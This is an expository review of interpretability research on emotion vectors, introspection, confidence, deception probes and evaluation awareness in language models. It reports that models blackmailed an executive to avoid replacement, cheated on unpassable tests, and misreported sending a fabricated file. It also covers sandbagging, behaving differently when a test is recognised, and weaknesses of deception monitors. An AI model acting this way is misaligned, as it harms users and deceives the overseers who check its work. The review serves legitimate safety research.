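Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The model had to convey the emotion without naming it. The researchers then ran all 205,200 stories through the model and averaged the residual-stream activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion e is

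v_e = (average over stories about e) − (average over all emotions).

They also removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

To check that the vectors respond to more than emotional words, the researchers wrote prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user says they have taken a certain dose of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large amounts. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that as the dose rises, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector becomes less active.

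Another version separates the possible meanings better. A user who has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol says they feel great, have no more pain and want to take more. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, even while the model was processing the user's words. The vector can't be representing a word for fear or the user's fear, because the message contains neither. It might represent the danger of the situation or the alarm that a suitable reply would express.

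Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector on the tokens that described an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over an alternative half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those whose activation correlated more positively with preference tended to raise an activity's score more when added (r = 0.85).

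The vectors also affected what the model did in longer tasks. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned that an executive was about to replace it and having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised the test and did not attempt blackmail. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small multiple of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to 0%. In programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it.

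These results leave little doubt that the model uses the vectors, but the two kinds of test support different interpretations. In the preference test, the researchers applied the vector only while the model read about an activity. The model may have processed the activity as more blissful, as if the text had described it that way. In the blackmail test, the researchers steered the model throughout, which changed its own behavior.

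### Whose emotion a vector marks

In ordinary conversations, a sad message often gets a sad or sympathetic reply, so it's hard to tell whether a vector concerns the user's message or the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts where the emotions in the two should differ. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity on the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity on the colon predicted activity during the reply better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the message did (r = 0.59). The same vectors therefore seem to concern the user's words during the user's turn and the coming reply during the Assistant's turn.

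The researchers next generated dialogues in which the human and the Assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. For each emotion, they computed four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

| Activations from | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Human's turn | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's turn | Other speaker | Present speaker |

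The two vectors for the present speaker were very similar, as were the two for the other speaker, but the two pairs were nearly orthogonal to each other. The pattern was the same when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither kind of vector is specific to the Assistant. The coding is relative to who is speaking, like "mine" and "yours" in Othello. The vectors from the original stories were closer to those for the present speaker.

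Relative coding matters for anyone who wants to monitor the Assistant's fear. In a simplified picture, let p and o be perpendicular directions of length 1 for fear in the present and the other speaker, and let a and u be the strength of the Assistant's and the user's fear. Then

on the Assistant's turn, h = a·p + u·o
on the user's turn, h = u·p + a·o.

Projecting onto p gives the current speaker's fear, which is the Assistant's on one turn and the user's on the next. Projecting onto p + o gives the sum of their fear, a + u, on both turns, which shows that someone is afraid but not who. To track only the Assistant's fear, a monitor has to use p when the Assistant is speaking and o when the user is.

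The real vectors are less clear-cut than this, because the vectors for the other speaker's emotion also seemed to contain some information about how the present speaker might react to it.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has just had terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Anthropic notes that when Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions for a while and may return to tracking Claude's at the end.

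Sofroniew and colleagues therefore trained a different probe to detect an emotion that a speaker has throughout a conversation, whether or not the speaker shows it. Each training dialogue had an introduction describing the speaker's emotion, one of 15, and the probe had to identify that emotion from the activations on the speaker's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the speaker does | Probe accuracy |
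|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The researchers did not report these figures as the discovery of a hidden emotional state, because the test dialogues came from the same generated collection as the training dialogues, and a probe can score well by learning peculiarities of that collection. They ran the probe on a large set of natural documents, a check that the story-based vectors had passed. The passages that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content, and its activity was very low overall, so they suspect that it had overfitted.

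This failure doesn't rule out a lasting state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could retrieve a speaker's emotion whenever the next word depends on it, without keeping any direction active in between. The researchers suggest that such a state, if it exists, probably takes this form or is encoded nonlinearly.

They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on how people act when they feel an emotion and is driven by these representations. They stress that the term implies nothing about whether the model has subjective experience, and none of the experiments addresses that question.

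### Replications in other models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis of the vectors, but not the steering, on Gemma 2 27B, a base model not trained to act as an assistant. The vectors' main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second axis correlated with arousal (how intense an emotion is) at 0.67, compared with 0.66 in Claude. This second match appeared only in later layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell didn't count it as replicated.

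A match with human ratings is weak evidence of any state in the model, because even the token embeddings, which have no access to context, had a valence correlation of 0.48. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model might show similar structure.

Hollowell also looked at the single token in a large text collection where each vector was most active. For 52.6% of the vectors, this token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word, compared with 66% for random directions. Many of the numerals were part of a placeholder for a person's name, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so the vectors' peak activity was a better guide to relevant passages than to relevant words.

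In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that the intended vector was the most active of 12 for 9 of 12 emotional messages. In prompts like the Tylenol one, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction. Steering with vectors associated with preferred activities lowered the scores, the opposite of the effect in Claude, and the pattern was very regular (r = −0.962). Hong attributes this to Llama's safety training, which may make it reject unsafe activities more strongly under positive steering. However, the shifts were about five Elo points or less, which would change an even choice by less than one percentage point. Hong also steered a single layer, while Sofroniew and colleagues steered several, so the reversal may be due more to the method than to Llama.

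Information that a probe can decode from a model may contribute little to the model's own output, as tests on two smaller models show. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) derived eight emotion directions from labelled Reddit comments and tested them on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A probe given only a tweet's projections onto these directions could tell whether the tweet was positive or negative with 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy. The researchers then had the models classify tweets with the emotion directions removed and, as a control, with random directions removed, matching the overall size of the change. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than the control did. On film reviews, the extra loss was even smaller and not statistically significant.

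Khan and colleagues use "emotion vector" to mean a direction associated with labelled emotional content. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) likewise states that it concerns emotion expressed in text, not emotion exhibited by models. Results about emotion in this sense can't confirm or refute claims about what governs a model's own behaviour.

### Emotions or situations?

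Stories about desperate people usually also describe people running out of options, so a vector averaged from such stories will contain both the emotion and the situation. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the situation may drive the model's behavior. The emotion vector would then be a proxy for the situation, and steering with it would still work because adding it would also change the model's representation of the situation.

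Peiris bases much of the argument on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that Anthropic published with that model. When the model was failing at a task, the "desperate" vector became more active, and it subsided once the model found a way to finish, even by cheating. This fits either a variable for desperation or one for "no options left". In tests of destructive behaviour, steering towards negative emotions such as paranoia made the model more careful, and so did steering towards perfectionism, which is a character trait. Peiris thinks both kinds of steering may simply put the model in a situation that calls for caution.

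In Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, sometimes with no sign of desperation in the text, while steering against "calm" increased cheating along with capital letters and frantic self-interruptions. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, more of it should show in the text. But people can also act out of desperation while sounding composed, so this is suggestive at best. In another case, vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as Mythos Preview presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but someone who believes a wrong proof may feel satisfied with it too.

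Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder and found active elements for concealment and for avoiding suspicion, but it hadn't reported the activity of the emotion vectors. If that activity showed little change during the episodes, a monitor based on the emotion vectors would miss an important kind of misbehaviour.

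That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show what the "desperate" vector represents in a programming task. To find that out, researchers would need texts that separate the emotion from the situation, such as one about a calm character who has no options left and one about a desperate character who has many.

### Whether the model knows a name

An emotion vector has a possible counterpart among the causes of the text, since writers and characters have emotions, but some network variables have no such counterpart. For example, two models can be given the same question about a basketball player, and one may be able to answer it while the other can't. That difference comes from the models' weights, not from the process that produced the question.

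Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for a variable of this kind in Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each dictionary element by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. They then chose the element with the highest minimum score across the four types of name, and chose an element for unknown names in the same way.

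The element for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the element for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers found these elements in the base model, but both also worked in the chat version, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. Steering the smaller chat model with the "unknown" element made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline to answer about a famous player. Steering with the "known" element made it invent facts about a nonexistent player. When the researchers changed the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, the model declined far less often.

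They also found part of the mechanism, which involves some attention heads in later layers that normally collect facts from the tokens of a name. Steering with the "unknown" element made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model could otherwise recall facts about it.

The evidence that the model uses these directions is strong, although the steering was heavy, at about twice the usual activation size. The label "known" is less certain, because how often a name occurred in the training text would predict most of the same results. A name can be familiar without the model knowing any facts about it. The directions also had only a slight effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name. So a variable can control whether a model answers while contributing little to what it reports about its own knowledge.

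Ferrando and colleagues also searched for elements that predict wrong answers. One element in an earlier Gemma chat model separated correct from incorrect answers before the model gave them, with an AUROC of 73.2 (guessing scores 50). But in ordinary text, the same element was active on statements such as a police report that a man's condition "was not disclosed". It may represent the general idea that something is unknown, whether the fact is missing from a news story or from the model's own knowledge. A researcher who saw only the question-answering data would have called it a feature for the model's uncertainty.

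### Confidence

A later paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), studies confidence in particular answers. It probed Gemma 3 27B at the last token before the answer, when the model had processed the question and the options but had not yet answered. The activations predicted both the confidence the model later stated (R² = 0.39) and a separate, calibrated measure of its confidence (R² = 0.58). The two predictions were largely independent, so the paper suggests that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal representation. It also concludes that whether the model abstains depends on internal signals of confidence, not on privileged access to whether the answer is correct.

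*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines when a model computes the confidence it states. Steering the activations next to the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. This suggests that the model had already stored an estimate, because the steering should have no effect if the model computed its confidence only when asked. The steering vectors didn't merely capture hedging words such as "maybe", since the answers contained none. The paper also reports that stated confidence reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

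### Concepts inserted into the activations

A model can describe itself correctly without access to its own activations. It may call itself a transformer, for example, because its training taught it to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out such explanations by changing the activations in a way the text doesn't reveal. Lindsey added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of several Claude models, told the models that a researcher might insert a "thought", and asked whether they detected one. One can get the vector for "bread" by recording the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words.

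A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought, identified the concept, and reported the detection before using the word for that concept. Without the last requirement, the model could have seen the word in its own output and inferred the insertion from it. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to detect one. Lucky guesses can't explain the successes, because the model also had to name the right concept. In one failed trial, where the inserted concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

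An inserted vector might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions to which the answer is normally no, and the insertions produced no additional yes answers. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought might be the easiest way to bring it up. When a variant of the prompt let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

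Success depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, inserting concepts raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspection only if the description is accurate, depends on that state, and does not get this dependence through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it has the state, instead of just turning the state into words. The experiments give good evidence for the first three conditions but only indirect evidence for the fourth. A fairly simple mechanism could produce the results, in which one variable marks activations as unusual for the context and the inserted vector separately makes the word "bread" more likely. The results with random vectors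 fit this account. At a much higher strength, these vectors led the model to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the concepts it named had no discernible pattern. Lindsey accepts that the mechanism may be shallow and narrowly specialised.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also argues that detection doesn't depend on what the concept is. In one of its controls, a model reads the transcript of another model's conversation and is asked whether a concept was inserted into that other model. If a model with only the transcript did as well as the model being tested, correct answers would not be evidence of access to internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) grades detection and identification separately, so a model that reports an inserted thought but names the wrong concept isn't credited with identifying it.

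*Latent Introspection* (2026) moves the insertion earlier in the conversation and asks the model about it afterwards. Half of the trials have no insertion. The paper reports that models can detect these insertions. This helps answer the worry about bias, because a vector that the researchers are no longer adding can't directly influence the answer.

According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), language models do not report injected pain states. The models were asked several kinds of question, since a model might fail one for reasons unrelated to introspection. They chose between pairs such as pain and sadness, described any unusual state in their own words, and completed a sentence beginning "Right now I feel". Some pairs, such as the ocean and bread, had nothing to do with feelings. A judge classified what each written answer described, seeing only the answer itself.

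A model's answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the state it describes. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) cites experiments in which models' reports about themselves changed when researchers removed a direction related to safety or suppressed features for deception and role play. A report can depend both on the state it describes and on how readily the model makes such reports, so these experiments don't refute Lindsey's result. But without an independent measure of the state, a changed report is poor evidence that the state has changed.

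Post-training can alter self-reports more generally. The same paper compared the probabilities a model assigned to sentences such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". After pretraining, the average log-probability was 0.15 higher for the "I" sentences than for the "you" sentences, but after supervised fine-tuning it was 0.36 lower. This may simply be because assistants in the training data often write about users' feelings and seldom about their own. The paper draws no conclusion about whether models represent themselves.

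Asking a model about its state may also change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) has models rate how happy they are from 0 to 9 during a conversation. It uses a probe to measure the corresponding variable before the question, after it, and at the same point in the original conversation without the question. If the rating matches only the measurement after the question, it may describe a state that the question produced.

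## Probes for deception and for awareness of being tested

Asking a model about its own state is least useful when the model might lie, so researchers have trained probes to detect deception from the activations. But a probe's score can rise because the text is about lying, as in a crime story, because the prompt tells the model to lie, because the model's answer is false but not meant to mislead, or because the model is trying to make someone believe something false. A probe can do very well on its own test data without distinguishing these cases.

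### The instruction-pair method

Goldowsky-Dill and others introduced a widely used deception probe in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. The training data pairs plain statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", with two system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation). One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply and record the residual-stream activations at each token of the reply. They then train a logistic regression on these activations to predict which prompt the model was given.

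Because the statement is the same in both cases, a probe can't use its topic or truth to predict the label. But the model also never lies in the training data, since it didn't choose the words and a true statement remains true after a dishonest prompt. The label records only which instruction the model received. The method assumes that an instruction to deceive puts a model in much the same state as deceiving for its own reasons.

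Natarajan and colleagues, like Goldowsky-Dill, leave out the last five tokens of each reply to make the probe rely on intent instead of content. After "The blue whale is the", the next word could be "largest" or "smallest", so the activations up to that point can't reflect whether the statement is true. The last tokens would be a problem even if the same statements were used with both the honest and deceptive instructions, because they reveal whether the reply obeys the instruction. A true statement obeys the honest instruction but not the deceptive one, so a probe trained on the last tokens could learn to detect disobedience.

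In the original study, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and concealing insider trading. But it also responded to some honest replies, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

### The case against a universal probe

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out what determines a probe's performance. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. But the prompts are the only difference between the two classes in training, so the choice of prompt pair would matter just as much if the probes detected the instruction instead of the intent.

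Natarajan and colleagues next wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained on the original prompt pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement averaged 0.721, and choosing the best type of deception for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the original probe scored 0.374 and a probe for that type of lie scored 0.697. They therefore recommend choosing a probe for the kind of deception that matters most in a given setting.

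The 0.797 is inflated because it comes from picking the best of 16 probes after seeing the results, but the advantage isn't just luck. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for each type of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases.

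These results are evidence against relying on any single prompt pair, but a probe trained on many kinds of deception could still work. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statement, from definitions to ethics. The probes transferred well between these kinds but scored only about 0.55 on two others. In one, the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

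The joint probe can't be detecting truth alone, because a true statement counts as honest in most of the datasets and as a lie in the last one. It's unclear whether the model uses the shared direction. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the shared direction made it slightly less confident in them.

### What the training data leaves open

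Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared probes trained on different kinds of data. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could separate true from false answers by detecting only the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character prompt.

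In another test, the true answers broke an instruction that the false answers followed. For example, the model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer was "(13)" and the wrong answer was "[11]". The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones, along with another difference between the two classes that the probe could have learned.

| Training data | Other difference between the classes | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
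|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same statements, honest or dishonest instruction | The instruction | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Honest or deceptive answers, followed by "Did you lie?" | The instruction | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | The character's situation | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True or false statements after a request for a fact | Whether the reply meets the request | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
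| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | Agreement with the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe, partly trained on instructions to answer wrongly | None found in these tests | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The two probes whose labels depended on an instruction fell below chance when both answers came after the same prompt. All five older probes in the table ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient correct one. The new probe's perfect score on that test isn't surprising, because its training data included true answers that broke an instruction. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is more informative, because it wasn't trained on any characters. Von Klinski and colleagues still expect other confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses a follow-up question was nearly perfect on the same-prompt test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 on the characters.

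In the study, a lie is any answer that contradicts the one the model gives as an ordinary assistant. When a model playing a flat-earther tells a user that the Earth is flat, the user has received false information but has not necessarily been deceived. The new probe is therefore good evidence that false content, as judged by the assistant's usual answers, can be decoded. This could help protect users from misinformation, even without detecting an intention to mislead.

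### Labels that depend on beliefs and intentions

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. The label depends on what the model believes and what it wants, and behaviour alone doesn't determine either. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we know it wants food and safety. We are unsure about both the beliefs and the goals of a language model. If it only converses, we also have no separate actions to compare with its words.

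Some deceptive behaviour may be little more than a reflex. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will infer. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. One test is to change what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro insisted that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and racing pulse, as a novelist might. MASK would label the reply dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction.

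A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But after MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself correctly. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, it was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

Smith and colleagues consider five remedies and find all of them useful but insufficient.

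| Proposed remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Researchers still have to establish the belief and decide how to treat fiction |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | This misses deception that the model doesn't write out, and a probe may learn to detect the writing |
| Fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and lie about it | Training may produce only a reflex, and the belief still needs checking |
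| Study deception in realistic tasks | Each case has more possible explanations |
| Train on simple lies and hope that the probe generalises | It may work, but confirming this requires the missing examples |

*Did you lie?* (2026) responds to the third difficulty by checking the beliefs of models trained to lie, including whether an implanted belief carries over to new situations. It also finds wrong labels in one existing test and supports the warning about relying on written reasoning. Such checks make the labels more credible, but they don't show that a model trained to lie resembles one that deceives for its own purposes.

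For narrower purposes, researchers can avoid the question of intent. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared what AI agents told users with records of what the agents had done. In one case, an agent couldn't forward a shipping label because the file was unreadable. It made its own file under the original name, sent that instead, and reported that it had sent the label. Researchers can tell from the record that this report was misleading without knowing what the agent intended.

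Zhang and colleagues then ran transcripts from Gemini models through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but flagged only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive transcripts at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. The probe may be useful for auditing, but GLM was only processing a record of another model's behaviour, so the probe's label describes the transcript and not GLM's intentions.

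### Transfer to other lies and settings

A probe that works on new topics may still depend on how the researchers asked for lies. The probes in *Rift* (2026) transferred perfectly between subjects such as geography and science. However, all the prompts for lies used the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

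Probes transfer less well when the kind of lie changes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a logistic probe for Mistral Small 3.1 24B on four kinds of lie at two layers, and its average AUROC was 0.47. It scored 0.76 and 0.84 when the model lied about its own identity or properties, but only 0.14 and 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the probe usually ranked the denials as more honest than the truthful replies. One possible reason is that the denials resemble the refusals that safety training encourages, although the study didn't test this. Probes trained on each test dataset averaged 0.93, but they used activations from a follow-up question, so this figure is only a rough guide to what the original activations contained.

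Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play data. It scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, while probes trained on those datasets scored 0.936 and 0.869. The role-play probe did nearly as well as those probes when it was restricted to about 15 principal components chosen with labels from the new dataset. Choosing components from a language model's descriptions of them, instead of those labels, raised its scores to 0.881 and 0.662. The role-play data contained a direction that transferred, but ordinary training didn't find it. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the model uses that direction.

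For practical purposes, transfer from instructed lies to spontaneous ones matters most. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that either instructed it to deceive or only gave it a reason to. Probes trained on instructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 89% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous deception. The latter reached 98% on instructed deception. These results are much more encouraging than those for Mistral. But when probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

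Steering showed the opposite asymmetry. Adding a direction from instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score in the spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100, while a direction from spontaneous fabrication raised it to 46. The most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was right only 53% of the time. A direction can therefore cause deception without being a good predictor of spontaneous deception. Adding it may have much the same effect as instructing the model to deceive.

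Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge whether statements were true. Instructing the models to answer deceptively changed the activity of sparse autoencoder elements considerably, especially in early to middle layers, while honest and neutral instructions produced similar activity. Researchers who compare instructed lies with honest answers could mistake this change for a general sign of deception.

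### Does the model recognise a test, or only its format?

Smith and colleagues found that larger, newer models generally considered most MASK prompts implausible as real instructions. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, the result may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and many have looked for it with probes trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. Such a probe may detect only the fixed formats common in benchmarks, such as multiple-choice questions.

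In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format and purpose of prompts separately for Llama 3.1 8B. One probe was trained on the usual data, and the other on all four combinations of format and purpose. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompt | Usual training | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question, fixed format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
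| User request rewritten in a fixed format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Line from a dialogue benchmark, free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first probe clearly responded to the benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without a benchmark format had almost no effect, so formal language wasn't the cause.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. It may have learned to recognise the prompts' sources, since its training and test prompts came from the same four collections. An opening line from a dialogue benchmark may also contain no sign that someone is testing the model. And the probe classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, which is odd if it detects evaluation in general. Devbunova claims only that the usual probes fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

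The cues a model uses to recognise a test may depend on its size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% for the largest, with 12 to 14 billion. The larger models more often recognised a benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. A model's explanations don't always reflect how it reached its answer, but a separate analysis of which tokens affected the classification also found that a larger model depended less heavily on a small number of tokens.

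They then tried to make the models reclassify 200 prompts as real use. Subtracting an evaluation direction from the activations worked for 27% of the prompts on average, rewriting the prompts to remove typical cues worked for 48%, and doing both worked for about 71%. The subtraction result shows that the direction affects how a model answers when asked whether a prompt is a test or real use. It doesn't show that the model makes this judgement without being asked, or that the judgement affects how it does the task.

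Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied what models say without being asked. They derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models tested, this direction separated benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The benchmark prompts and ordinary conversations also differed in format and topic, so Devbunova's objection applies too.

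The models rarely mentioned being tested, and the direction predicted these mentions poorly. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was weaker than for random directions. Yet in steering experiments on models from two families, pushing the activations towards the evaluator side could increase their mentions of tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A direction that stands for the topic of evaluators could have the same effect, just as a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to mention bread.

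Some researchers have instead trained a model to behave differently when it is being tested, so that they can measure the behaviour. The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) produces a particular marker. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, while stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The paper points out that a model can be evaluated while it is deployed. A direction derived from contrasting tests with deployment may therefore mix two variables. Steering with vectors was less effective than changing the prompt.

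Hua and others also trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, and Devbunova reports that removing one direction from its activations suppressed this behaviour. This comes closer to showing that the model acts on a judgement that it is being tested, because removing the direction changed its behaviour, not only its comments about tests. But the researchers trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows that a network can have such a variable, not that ordinary training produces one.

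Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no such special training, yet its final version often recognised Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail scenario as a test and behaved well. This hints that recognising the test may have caused the good behaviour. Researchers could check by removing the evaluation direction while leaving the scenario unchanged. If blackmail then became more common, they would also need to check that the direction didn't represent general caution, for example by removing it in a scenario the model takes to be real.
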